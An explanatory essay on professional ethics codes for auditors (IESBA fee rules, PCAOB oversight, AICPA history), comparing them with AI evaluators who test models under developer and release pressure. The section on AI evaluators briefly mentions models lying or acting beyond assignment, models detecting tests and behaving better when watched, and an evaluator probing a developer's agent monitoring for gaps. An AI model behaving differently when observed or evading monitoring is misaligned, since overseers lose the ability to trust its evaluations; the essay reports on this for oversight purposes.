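# Professional codes of ethics and the decisions of auditors and AI evaluators under commercial pressure

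## What auditors and evaluators do, and who pays them

A professional code of ethics is a set of written rules and principles that members of an occupation accept as binding on their work, whoever employs them. Doctors, engineers and accountants all have one. Among accountants, the code is most demanding for auditors, because they judge a company's accounts and that company usually chooses and pays them. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for danger are now in a similar position. They judge the products of a few developers and depend on those developers for access to the systems and sometimes for money.

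### The audit and the audit opinion

A company's financial statements are its managers' account of what it earned, owns and owes. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines those statements and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, explains in *What is an audit?* (2025) that auditors offer "reasonable assurance", meaning that they have reduced the risk of missing a material misstatement to an acceptably low level, not that every figure is right. A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of people who use the statements, and even a small fraud can be material simply because it is a fraud. Auditors therefore work out where serious errors are most likely, spend most of their time there, and leave trivial errors alone.

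Much of this depends on judgement. The FRC concedes that nobody can put a number on "acceptably low". Many figures in accounts are also estimates, such as how many customers will pay their overdue bills or how much last year's stock will sell for. An auditor who finds management's estimate optimistic has to decide whether it is actually wrong, and two honest auditors could decide differently.

The opinion is short and follows a set form. An "unqualified" opinion means that the auditor found the financial statements fair in all material respects. Under *AS 3101*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a report with an unqualified opinion must also state that management is responsible for the statements and that the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them. An auditor who is not satisfied can give a qualified opinion (fair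 except for a named matter), give an adverse one (not fair), or decline to give any. Much of the work happens before the auditor gives an opinion. Auditors find errors and the company corrects them before publication, which the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) counts among the main benefits of an audit. As a result, someone who reads a report with an unqualified opinion cannot tell whether the auditor challenged management or, if so, who prevailed.

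Shareholders, potential investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion when they decide where to put their money and on what terms. Employees and suppliers may also use the accounts to judge whether the company will last.

### Why the company chooses and pays

A company pays for its own audit partly because it has to have one. Federal law has required companies listed on US exchanges to publish audited accounts for more than 90 years, according to the PCAOB. The company also benefits, because lenders may make an audit a condition of a loan, and investors may accept a lower return if an outsider has checked the company's figures. Thousands of scattered shareholders would find it hard to commission an audit themselves, and the auditor would still need full access to the company's books.

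The result is an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the party being judged chooses and pays its judge. This is common around the world, and credit rating agencies work the same way, as ISBInsight, the magazine of the Indian School of Business, notes in an article on a study of Korean audits. The study found no support for the idea that audits would improve if someone other than the client chose the auditor, so the harm can't be taken for granted. Accountancy bodies in many countries adopt or build on the code written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). IESBA's *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) observes that users of accounts generally accept client-paid fees, but it also classes every such fee as a threat to the auditor's independence.

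US law limits managers' control over their auditor to some extent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, makes a committee of the board "directly responsible" for hiring and firing the auditor and setting the fee. In theory, according to Accounting Today's *Gary Gensler has an auditing problem*, executives cannot punish an awkward auditor if the committee is in charge. But the committee is still part of the company, and the audit firm still wants to keep the contract. *Accounting's Big Lie*, from the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says a big company may pay its auditor tens of millions of dollars a year, with no fixed end to the income. POGO is a campaigning critic and its tone reflects that, but its claim about the basic conflict is no stronger than IESBA's.

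### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors are supposed to act for the people who use the accounts, no matter who pays them. This requires two kinds of independence. Auditors are independent in fact (IESBA's term is "independence of mind") when the client's influence does not affect their judgement. They are independent in appearance when an informed outsider would believe that they are independent in fact.

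Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose an auditor owns no shares in the client, has no friends there, and meets every formal rule, but lets a doubtful figure pass because the firm might lose the client if the auditor objected. The auditor still looks independent to outsiders but is no longer independent in fact. Now suppose an auditor inherits a large block of the client's shares and audits the company as severely as ever. The auditor's judgement is still sound, but sensible investors would not trust it. IESBA deals with the inherited shares by barring members of the audit team and their immediate families from holding any direct financial interest in the client. It can do that because shareholdings leave a record. So many of the detailed rules concern appearances because an auditor's state of mind leaves no such record.

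### The forms of client pressure

Client pressure is any prospect of gain or loss, controlled by the party being judged, that pushes towards a favourable judgement. In an invented example, a clothing retailer values its unsold coats at £40 million, but the audit team thinks they will fetch £31 million. Writing off the £9 million difference would turn the year's profit into a loss, and the finance director politely disagrees with the team.

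The retailer can hire another audit firm next year. IESBA forbids audit fees that depend on the outcome, so the auditor isn't paid for a clean opinion as such, but it could lose the fees of later years. That loss matters more when the client provides more of the firm's income. For listed companies and other clients of public importance, IESBA's extra rules on dependence start when one client supplies more than 15% of the firm's total fees two years running. IESBA also recognises a threat when a client is small for the whole firm but provides most of the work of one partner or local office.

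The audit firm may also sell the retailer tax advice or computer systems. If those services bring in much more than the audit does, the firm could lose that larger income in a dispute over coats. IESBA forbids firms to reward a lead audit partner for selling such services to the partner's own client, which suggests that the temptation is natural.

Deadlines also put pressure on the auditor. If the company has announced that it will publish its results on Thursday and the dispute begins on Monday, further tests on the stock will delay the results, and investors will notice. Accepting £40 million, or splitting the difference, causes no problems that week.

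Personal ties are harder to see. An auditor who has worked with the same finance director for eight years may be, in IESBA's phrase, "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". A younger member of the team may hope to work for the retailer one day, and so may hesitate to press the finance director about the coats. IESBA's code has separate sections on family and personal relationships, employment with a client, and long association with a client.

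None of this requires a threat or a bribe. IESBA lists both conscious and unconscious bias among the things that affect an auditor's judgement, and the auditor in the example may sincerely come to believe that £38 million is a fair figure for the coats.

### What an AI evaluator does

AI evaluators examine AI systems, or the companies that build them, for risks to other people. In a typical test, they give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a system could help somebody break into a company's network or build a biological weapon. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned.

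Evaluators also review a company's safety practices, which is closer to what an auditor does. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) lists both kinds of work among its projects. In 2026 it reviewed part of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risks of its own systems, and it tried to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents to find gaps.

The developer decides whether to release a model, and the results can inform that decision. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers test a model, fix the problems they find, test again, and then decide whether to release it. If a model is found to be good at hacking, the developer might make it refuse certain requests from the general public. Evidence of bad behaviour might lead to disclosure or a postponed launch.

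Evaluators have much less established guidance and science to rely on than auditors. Auditors measure accounts against published accounting standards and report in a prescribed form. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports include, although several organisations have voluntarily adopted a set of minimum conditions. The science is also young. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was very hard to be sure that results hold outside the test settings. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Even so, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, ranked evaluation results among the best evidence about the safety of these models. Weak standards leave more room for argument when an evaluator has to make a decision under pressure.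 If an auditor and a finance director can differ by £9 million over coats, an evaluator and a developer can differ much more over how much it matters that a model sometimes helps with a dangerous laboratory procedure.

### In-house, third-party and embedded evaluators

In-house evaluators work for the developer. They know the systems well and can test them early, but the developer sets their salaries and controls their prospects of promotion. They may also own shares in the company, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out for independent evaluators.

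Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer. They can bring specialist knowledge that the developer lacks and test a system in ways that insiders would not think of. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their conclusions less rigorous. Until recently they often saw only the final version, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise long before that, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo Research has a stake in this argument because it is an evaluator that wants closer access, but the point about timing does not depend on that interest.

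An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees. A month later, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and company hardware, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Embedded evaluators see far more than other outsiders do, but they also work and socialize with the people they review, and that familiarity can make an auditor too accepting of a client's work.

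Evaluators are funded in different ways. Anthropic pays Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thought pooled or government funding would be better. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and free use of their models. Access may matter more than fees to many evaluators, because they can't evaluate a model without it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her secondhand account of unnamed evaluators proves little about how often they hold back, but it describes the same fear that an auditor has of losing a client.

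AI evaluators also face versions of the other pressures on auditors. Accenture has separate business with Anthropic, promoting the use of its AI tools in companies. The field is small enough that evaluators and developers' staff have often met before. Evaluators also work to a launch date instead of a company's reporting date, which creates what one can call release pressure, the client pressure that comes from a planned launch and the cost of delaying it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

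### What a code might add

Auditors and evaluators already answer to law, contract and conscience. The law punishes fraud and makes companies get audits, but it does not settle whether the coats are worth £31 million or £38 million, and NPR found no law that required developers to use outside evaluators. A contract binds the auditor or evaluator to the party that wants the favourable answer, and it can give that party a say over what an evaluator publishes. Conscience varies from person to person and can be biased without the person noticing, like the rest of their judgement. A code differs from all three because colleagues share it and wrote it before the dispute began. The question is what it adds when the company being judged wants a particular answer. It may help some auditors resist pressure they would otherwise have given in to. But the auditors who follow the code might have resisted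 anyway, and the others might interpret the rules to allow the company's figure.

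## Codes that state duties and codes that serve a purpose

The clothing retailer's auditor, who thinks that coats valued at £40 million will sell for only £31 million, could refuse to accept the higher figure for two kinds of reason. In a duty-based code, the rules are moral obligations that hold even when breaking them would be advantageous or seem harmless, so the auditor refuses because accepting the figure would be dishonest. In an instrumental code, the rules are justified by what they achieve, such as public trust, reliable work or protection of the occupation's market. Under this kind of code, the auditor refuses because audits would be worthless if auditors accepted whatever their clients wanted.

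Real codes mix duties and purposes. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), which contains its rules on audit fees, begins with an instrumental reason for ethics standards, the board's belief that good ones contribute to "public trust and confidence in the accountancy profession". But the same code's principle of integrity requires accountants to be honest and doesn't mention what honesty is good for.

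The difference matters most when breaking a rule looks harmless. Suppose the auditor is confident that the retailer can absorb the loss next spring and that nobody will ever hear about the dispute. One signature will hardly affect public trust, so an auditor who cares about the rule only for the sake of trust has an argument for signing. The usual answer is that the purpose justifies having the rule, and that people shouldn't reconsider it in each case, just as drivers should stop at a red light on an empty road. Nearly every auditor under pressure can find an argument that their case is harmless, and some will be wrong. This answer is good, but an auditor who accepts it must still risk losing a client for a rule that seems to do nothing useful this time. Probably few people would do that unless they also felt the rule as a duty.

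A duty-based code avoids this problem, but an instruction to be honest is little help to an auditor who can't tell whether the coats are worth £31 million or £38 million.

### Whether a profession can legislate ethics

The philosopher John Ladd thought the idea of a code of professional ethics was confused. In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), he argued that ethics is open-ended reflection in which people reach principles by argument, so an association can't settle an ethical question by issuing a rule. A rule with penalties is something like a law, and a member who obeys it to avoid the penalty isn't acting on an ethical judgement. Ladd also denied that professionals have a special ethics, since they owe other people the same things everyone else does. He worried that codes could make matters worse by making professionals complacent and by drawing their attention to small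 questions of conduct and away from what the profession does to society.

Ladd seems right about the duty to be honest. Accountants had that duty before any board wrote it down, and they would still have it if the board deleted it. His argument works less well against the detailed rules. In December 2020, 14 of the 15 IESBA members present voted for the revised fee rules, under which a firm must normally stop auditing a listed client that has supplied more than 15% of its fees for five years in a row. Reflection alone would not have produced exactly those numbers. But firms need a line to know when to leave, and a vote is a reasonable way to draw it. Ladd could reply that this is law, not ethics. That disagreement is partly about a word, but it leaves open why an accountant should feel any moral obligation to respect a line that a board chose.

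Michael Davis's 1991 essay *Thinking Like an Engineer*, republished by the Online Ethics Center in 2009, describes a profession as a group of people who cooperate to serve an ideal because they can serve it better together than alone. Their code is an agreement about how to do so. An engineer who refuses to cut corners may lose the work to one who will. If nearly all engineers keep the agreement, each risks less by refusing, because the client will have trouble finding an engineer who will cut corners.

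The same reasoning applies to the coats. If the retailer's auditor expects other firms to accept £40 million, refusing will probably lose the client without protecting investors. If the auditor expects them to refuse too, the retailer gains nothing by leaving. How well this works depends on how many firms keep the agreement. Suppose the retailer could approach five other firms, each of which would independently refuse nine times out of ten. The chance that all five would refuse is about 59%, so the retailer has roughly a four in ten chance of finding one that would agree. It would still have to find out which one, and investors might wonder why it had changed auditors. But even if most firms keep the agreement most of the time, the honest ones can lose clients to those that don't.

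Davis also writes, in the encyclopedia article *Ethics and engineering*, that the profession never accepts the excuse that someone didn't agree to the code, because people commit themselves to it when they claim to be engineers. They benefit from other people's trust in the title and from their colleagues' restraint, so it would be unfair to take those benefits and then undercut the colleagues who provide them. On this account, a code starts as an instrument and becomes a duty once members rely on each other to keep it.

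It is less clear that accountants have agreed to anything. IESBA counts more than 130 jurisdictions that adopt, use or refer to its code. In some of them the code applies through legislation or regulation, so an accountant has to follow it whether or not colleagues do. Davis's argument from fairness still applies there, since the accountant benefits from the title, but the code is an agreement only in a rather loose sense.

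The way a profession writes its code could make the agreement among its members more real. Mark Frankel, in *Professional Codes* (1989), valued the drafting process because it helps members reach a consensus about their values. IESBA's fee rules went through a long version of this process. According to *Basis for Conclusions* (2021), IESBA's staff's explanation of the rules, a working group began gathering facts in July 2015, and the board published a draft in January 2020 and received 64 comment letters from regulators, accountancy bodies, audit firms and others. This is more like an agreement among organisations than among individual auditors, and a junior auditor may never have heard of it.

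### What is in the international code

Frankel divided codes into three types. Aspirational codes state ideals to strive for, educational codes explain their provisions with commentary, and regulatory codes contain detailed rules for judging conduct and settling complaints. These types describe how a code works, not why anyone should follow it, so a regulatory rule can still state a moral duty. The IESBA code is both regulatory and educational because its paragraphs marked "R" are requirements and those marked "A" explain how to apply them. Even its broadest principles are requirements, so it is less aspirational than it may sound.

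Part 1 of the code applies to all professional accountants and contains the five principles and the method for dealing with threats to them. Part 2 is for accountants who work in business, Part 3 is for those in public practice, including auditors, and Parts 4A and 4B contain the independence standards. IESBA issued the current edition in October 2025. It includes new standards for people who check companies' sustainability reports, and most of these standards take effect in December 2026.

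The retailer's finance director, if a professional accountant, is therefore subject to the same five principles as the auditor. IESBA (2026) states that Part 2 also covers accountants in public practice in their dealings with their own firm. Its section on pressure to breach the principles therefore applies when a partner at the firm presses a junior auditor to drop the dispute over the coats.

The first two principles matter most in that dispute. Integrity means being straightforward and honest. Objectivity means not letting bias, a conflict of interest or undue influence compromise one's judgement. Professional competence and due care means keeping up one's knowledge and working diligently, which here would include checking what similar coats have sold for. Confidentiality means keeping what one learns at work private, though accountants also have duties to respond when they find illegal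 acts. Professional behaviour means obeying the law and avoiding conduct that discredits the profession. This last principle is the most instrumental of the five, because it is concerned with harm to the profession's reputation.

IESBA presents the code's requirements as a way to support accountants in acting in the public interest, so the public interest is the purpose behind all five principles rather than a sixth principle. An auditor therefore can't defend a favourable opinion by saying that the client wanted it. But the public interest is too broad an idea to help much in deciding what a coat is worth.

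IESBA uses the term "threats" for things that make the principles harder to follow, and it sorts them into five categories. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Threat | How it arises | In the retailer's audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest | A financial or personal interest could influence judgement | The firm wants to keep the retailer's fees |
| Self-review | An accountant relies on earlier work by the same person or firm | The firm designed the retailer's stock records and now has to check them |
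| Advocacy | Promoting a client's position weakens objectivity | The firm argued in a tax dispute that the retailer values its stock correctly |
| Familiarity | A close or long relationship reduces scepticism | The lead auditor has known the finance director for eight years |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure deters objective action | The finance director mentions that the audit contract is up for renewal |

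Under the threats-and-safeguards method, accountants first identify any threats to their compliance with the principles. For each threat, they then ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the accountant still complies and, where it matters, is still independent. If the threat is too great, they must eliminate its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline or end the work.

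### A client that provides a fifth of an office's fees

Suppose the local office auditing the retailer earns £10 million a year in fees, including £2 million from the retailer (£1.2 million for the audit and £800,000 for tax advice). The whole firm earns £500 million, so the retailer provides 20% of the office's fees but only 0.4% of the firm's.

The threat is fairly easy to identify because the retailer matters far more to the office than to the firm. But IESBA's fee rules refer only to a "large proportion" of an office's revenue, without giving a percentage, so the firm has to decide whether a fifth counts as one.

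To evaluate the threat, the firm considers how important the retailer is to the office and how much the partners' pay depends on its fees. It can also consider conditions that lower the risk, such as an outside body that reviews the quality of its audits. If a third of the lead partner's bonus depended on keeping the retailer, an informed outsider would have good reason to doubt the partner's independence in the dispute over the coats, so the firm would need to act.

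The firm can't eliminate the threat without giving up the retailer, because every fee paid by a client counts as a threat, but it can reduce it. IESBA's examples of safeguards include making sure that the client's fees don't significantly influence the partner's pay, having someone outside the audit team review the work, selling the client fewer other services, and finding more clients. If the firm gave up the tax work, the retailer would provide £1.2 million of the office's remaining £9.2 million, or about 13%. Changing the partner's bonus would be quicker and would deal directly with the partner's reason to give in. A reviewer from another office would still work for the firm, but the retailer is a very small client for the firm as a whole, so the reviewer would have much less to lose than the partner. If none of this were enough, the firm would have to end the audit.

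If the same 20% is instead a share of the whole firm's fees, IESBA applies numerical limits. These are stricter for public interest entities, meaning listed companies and other clients of public importance.

| Where the client provides 20% of fees | What the firm has to do |
| --- | --- |
| One office of a large firm | Evaluate the threat and choose safeguards if it is too great; no numerical limit applies |
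| A whole firm, where the client is not a public interest entity | Use the general method; a special rule on outside review starts only above 30% for five years in a row |
| A whole firm, where the client is a public interest entity | From the second year above 15%, consider a review by an outside accountant before giving the opinion, and arrange it if it would be an effective safeguard; normally leave after the fifth year |

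A firm may continue auditing a public interest entity beyond the five-year limit if there is a compelling reason, such as a lack of other firms able to do the audit, and a regulator or professional body agrees that staying on is in the public interest. An outside accountant must then review the audit each year before the firm gives its opinion.

A clear weakness of the method is that the firm that would lose the fees also decides whether they are a problem, and it has to imagine what an informed third party would think. IESBA's staff accept in the *Basis for Conclusions* that firms "might often conclude that the threats are at an acceptable level", because the client's governance and the firm's compliance with regulation and professional standards already reduce them. This may be true of most audits. But a partner who has come to believe that £38 million is fair for the coats could just as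 sincerely believe that an outsider would see no problem with the bonus.

Even with that weakness, the method, unlike a bare duty of honesty, lets the firm change how it pays the partner before anyone has counted the coats, when no particular figure is at stake. The firm can do this without accusing the partner of anything. But the partner and the reviewer still have to judge the value of the coats from the evidence.

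### The same duty as a principle and as a rule

The fee provisions state the duty not to depend too heavily on a client as both a principle and a specific rule. Under the principle, a firm must deal with the threat when a client provides a "large proportion" of its fees. The rule requires the firm to consider an outside review when fees from a public interest entity exceed the 15% limit two years in a row.

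The principle covers situations that its drafters didn't foresee, such as a partner whose career depends on one small client. But it is easy to evade by interpretation. A firm can decide that 20% isn't large, or that its safeguards are good enough, and it may believe this. Someone who later disagrees will find it hard to show that the firm broke the principle rather than just judged poorly.

The rule is much harder to reinterpret, since a partner's opinion doesn't change whether a client provides more than 15% of the fees. But firms can evade it by changing the timing of their work. A client that provided 16% of the fees one year, 14% the next, and then 16% and 14% again would never exceed the limit for two years in a row. The firm could move some tax work into January and stay within the rule while depending on the client as much as before.

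Combining a principle with a rule helps. The firm with the alternating percentages avoided the rule, but it would still have to deal with a "large proportion" of its fees under the principle. Many rules also depend on vague words, though. IESBA extends its ban on outcome-based audit fees to some other services for audit clients, in certain cases only if the fee is material to the firm, and somebody has to decide what is material. In its comments on the draft fee provisions, IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, noted that some of them had become rules instead of principles, which created its own difficulties in using them. It also warned that terms such as "significance" and "appropriate reviewer" could make the provisions less effective. The final text still relies on appropriate reviewers. It takes experiments to find out whether people under pressure behave better under a principle or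 a rule.

### How the American code changed

Codes can move from one type to the other. The American accountants' institute, now the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), approved its first rules of professional conduct on April 9, 1917, according to a list at the University of Mississippi. Preston, Cooper and colleagues (1995), in *Changes in the code of ethics of the U.S. accounting profession*, compared the 1917 code with the 1988 code and found that accountants had changed how they justified their profession to the public. In 1917 the justification was good character. On this view, people learned to be upright at home and at school, and misconduct was the fault of flawed individuals, so the profession needed few rules. By 1988 technique had replaced character as the justification. The code's language was legal and technical, and members were to rely on rules and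 professional judgement.

New Zealand's accountants made a similar change. *From legitimacy by character to legitimacy by image* contrasts their short code of 1927, which used the ideas of virtue ethics, with a later code that is much longer, more legalistic and more concerned with public relations. The later code mixes three philosophical positions. The similarity between the two countries suggests that the American change did not have purely local causes.

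Two American bans show how one rule can have several justifications. For decades the institute forbade its members to advertise or to submit competitive bids. A member could defend the bans as a duty, because touting for business was beneath a professional, or as a way to protect the quality of audits, because auditors who competed on price would skimp on their work. A critic could say that the bans only protected established firms from competition. The institute gave up the ban on competitive bidding in 1972 to settle an antitrust case brought by the US Justice Department. It dropped its general ban on advertising in 1978, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that states could not stop lawyers from advertising their prices for routine services.

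Also in 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the argument about quality in a case over a similar ban on competitive bidding. The National Society of Professional Engineers had defended its ban by claiming that price competition would endanger public safety. The ruling limits Davis's idea that a code protects members from less scrupulous competitors. Members can agree not to approve unsafe designs or false accounts, but they can't use the agreement to keep prices up, even if low prices do lead to worse work.

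IESBA no longer treats low audit fees as dishonourable in themselves and judges them by their effect on the auditor. Under its fee rules, setting a fee is a business decision for the firm. If the client has pushed the fee down, the firm considers whether this threatens its independence, and it might ask someone outside the audit to check that the fee is reasonable for the work.

*Historical Development of the Code of Ethics of the US Public Accounting Profession* takes a harsher view of the American history, arguing that the code's main purpose has been to regulate accounting practice, not to make accountants more ethical, and that accountants changed it out of economic interest when the market for their services changed. *An examination of the ethical discourse of the US public accounting profession* makes much the same argument about a century of revisions. Both extend the work of Preston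 and colleagues, so they are not really independent support for it. The lifting of the two bans only partly fits their account. The market did drive the change, but the institute gave up the ban on bidding because the government sued, which is hard to describe as accountants pursuing their own interest.

Codes have moved in both directions. For years, the AICPA disciplined members only for breaking its rules, and some critics thought this did little for ethical judgement. In December 2015 it put into effect a conceptual framework, modelled on the international one, that requires accountants to consider threats no specific rule covers.

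### Whose interests the codes serve

Sivakumar Velayutham argued in *The accounting profession's code of ethics* (2003) that the profession's codes have moved from moral responsibility to technical specifications for a service. In his view, this makes them codes of quality assurance rather than codes of ethics.

Much of the fee section supports him. It covers percentages, time limits, reviewers and disclosures, and it refers firms to separate standards on quality management. A manufacturer might control defects in much the same way. A firm could complete every step without anyone asking whether the £40 million figure was true. But the code still requires integrity and objectivity, and quality assurance isn't obviously a bad thing for it to provide. A reviewer with nothing at stake might correct a bias that an auditor hasn't noticed and won't correct by trying harder to be honest.

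Lee Parker's objection in *Professional Accounting Body Ethics* (1994) goes further. He argued that accountants' codes serve private interests as well as the public interest, because they help the profession prevent outside interference and preserve its members' authority, income and status. For example, the old ban on advertising limited competition and made accountants appear to be above ordinary commerce.

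The modern fee rules are harder to classify. A rule that makes a firm give up its most valuable client after five years doesn't seem designed to protect the firm's income. But the *Basis for Conclusions* also shows the limits of what the board was willing to review. The body that oversees IESBA had said that the business model of audit firms, which sell other services alongside audits, could be a barrier to real independence, and had recommended an in-depth review. IESBA left the business model out of its work on fees because, it said, the issue was complex and regulators, investors, firms and others all needed to take part. Its staff explained that even the decision to call client-paid fees a threat was "not intended to cause this practice to be changed". The documents are consistent with an innocent explanation, that a board that writes ethics standards can't redesign an industry, and with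 the one Parker would give, that a profession's code rarely threatens the way the profession makes its money.

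## How codes are enforced

Breaking a professional code can lead to anything from a bad conscience to a $100 million fine. A fine depends on somebody discovering the breach, while conscience can apply to every decision an auditor makes.

### From conscience to fines

A partner who accepts a value of £38 million for the retailer's coats while believing they will sell for £31 million knows about the breach without any investigation. Professional bodies try to strengthen conscience through training. Many accountants must pass an ethics exam to get a licence and take further courses to keep it.

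Colleagues can also disapprove, and a professional body can investigate a complaint and expel a member. The employer has more power, because it controls pay and promotion and can act before it publishes an opinion. For example, it can use software to check whether its staff own shares in clients. But the employer is also the one that would lose the retailer's fees.

A public licensing body can end an accountant's career by revoking their license, but it usually acts only after someone has brought it a serious case. Public inspectors select audits and read the files to look for problems that nobody has complained about. Their findings can lead to fines. Investors who have lost money can also sue the firm for far more than it earned from the audit.

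Even a large fine may not deter a firm that is unlikely to be caught. Suppose the firm makes a profit of £400,000 a year from the retailer, and inspectors have a one in fifty chance of discovering that it gave in over the coats. A fine would have to exceed £20 million to outweigh a single year's profit. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation would add to the cost of being caught. The partner has more to fear than the firm, because the partner could lose a licence.

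Duty-based provisions, such as integrity and objectivity, depend mostly on conscience and training because they concern what the auditor believed and why, which other people can only infer. Instrumental provisions, such as IESBA's 15% limit on fees from one client, depend more on the firm's controls and on inspection, because anyone with the firm's accounts can check them. Conscience does little to enforce the fee limit, since few people feel guilty about slightly exceeding it. Fines and bans can support either kind of provision if there is enough evidence.

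### Why a principle is harder to prosecute

To prove that the partner lacked integrity over the coats, a regulator has to show that the £38 million figure was wrong and that the partner knew or didn't care. The firm's records are enough to prove a breach of the fee limit. "Integrity" is also a broad word, so an accountant could reasonably call it unfair to lose a licence for conduct that nobody had previously counted as a breach.

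Regulators can avoid some of this by accusing auditors of bad work instead of bad motives. If the partner never checked what similar coats had sold for, the gap will be visible in the file, and nobody has to prove dishonesty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought such cases. Its *Framework for Enhancing the Quality of Financial Information Through Improvement of Oversight* (2002) cites sanctions against auditors who hadn't responded properly to signs of fraud and others who hadn't acquired the specialised knowledge an audit needed. However, a dishonest auditor who keeps a tidy file is hard to catch this way.

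### The end of self-regulation in the United States

Until 2002, American auditors of listed companies largely supervised themselves. Accounting firms reviewed each other's quality controls, the Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, monitored those reviews, and the AICPA disciplined its members. The SEC could also punish auditors, but it relied on the profession for routine supervision.

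The SEC concluded in 2002 that this system was not producing credible results. An independent consultant had found numerous breaches of the independence rules at one firm, yet the firm's next peer review did not mention any need to improve its independence controls. When the Public Oversight Board discussed reviewing firms' independence controls, the AICPA section that represented those firms threatened to stop paying for the reviews. Disciplinary panels met in private and generally saw only public records and whatever the accused accountant was "willing to provide". Their heaviest penalty was expulsion from the AICPA, which did not directly affect an accountant's right to audit listed companies.

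The SEC was arguing for replacing the system, so it naturally stressed the failures. But most of its criticisms concern design flaws that better people could not have fixed. A supervisor whose funding depends on the firms it supervises is in much the same position as an auditor who depends on a client.

The SEC proposed a private oversight board dominated by people from outside the profession after more than 700 companies had corrected their published earnings in three years and Enron's bankruptcy had brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in July 2002 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

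A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States, so losing its registration shuts it out of that market. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least every three years. Inspectors examine selected audits and the firm's quality controls. The PCAOB publishes the failings they find in individual audits, but the law keeps criticisms of quality controls secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months. The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing listed companies, and revoke registrations. The SEC can review these sanctions.

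Listed companies and brokers provide most of the PCAOB's funding through a compulsory fee, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026), so the funding doesn't depend on auditors' goodwill. But the SEC appoints the board and approves the budget, which it cut by 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026. In January 2026, the SEC chose a chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the audit firm EY, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). That background gives him expertise an outsider would lack, but it also brings the regulator closer to the profession than the law's design might suggest.

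### EI 1000 and the auditor who disagrees with a superior

In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the AICPA's ethics rules as a temporary measure, but the main rule on integrity and objectivity, ET 102, has stayed in force for more than twenty years. Under its replacement, *EI 1000, Integrity and Objectivity*, auditors must be honest and candid, must not knowingly or recklessly misrepresent facts, and must not subordinate their professional judgement. They must also be impartial, intellectually honest and free of conflicts of interest. The standard expressly covers training as well as audits.

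Its most practical part concerns disagreements with a supervisor. Suppose the clothing retailer is listed in New York, and a junior auditor objects when the partner accepts £40 million for the coats. The junior should first do some research or consult someone to judge whether the partner's approach breaks any professional or legal requirement. If the approach has sufficient support, the junior can let the matter drop. If it doesn't, and may be a violation, the junior should tell the partner's superior or senior management. The junior should also consider writing down the facts, the requirements and the names of those involved. If management still doesn't act properly, the junior should consider whether they have a duty to tell someone outside the firm, such as a regulator or the client's audit committee, and whether to stay.

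The last steps are weaker than they may look, because "should consider" in PCAOB standards only requires an auditor to think about an action, whereas "should" requires the auditor to take it unless there is a good reason not to. The junior must raise the concern within the firm but doesn't have to resign, and EI 1000 itself doesn't require a report to anyone outside the firm.

In *New PCAOB Ethics Standard Could Change Auditor Malpractice Cases*, Slack-Jorgensen overstates the duty when she reports that EI 1000 tells auditors to keep records of such disputes, but she makes a good point about lawsuits. People who sue auditors often have to reconstruct an audit from witnesses' memories years later, and a note written at the time would be better evidence. It could also protect an auditor who followed the steps in good faith. But a firm that worries about lawsuits may not welcome a memo explaining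 why its partner is wrong, and the junior auditor will know that.

ET 102 already included similar steps for disputes about preparing financial statements or recording transactions, and EI 1000 extends them to disputes about any professional or legal requirement. The procedure makes part of a broad principle easier to enforce, because whether the junior told a superior is a question of fact. It helps less with a figure like £38 million, because a partner can probably find sufficient support for it, and the procedure then ends before the junior has to tell anyone.

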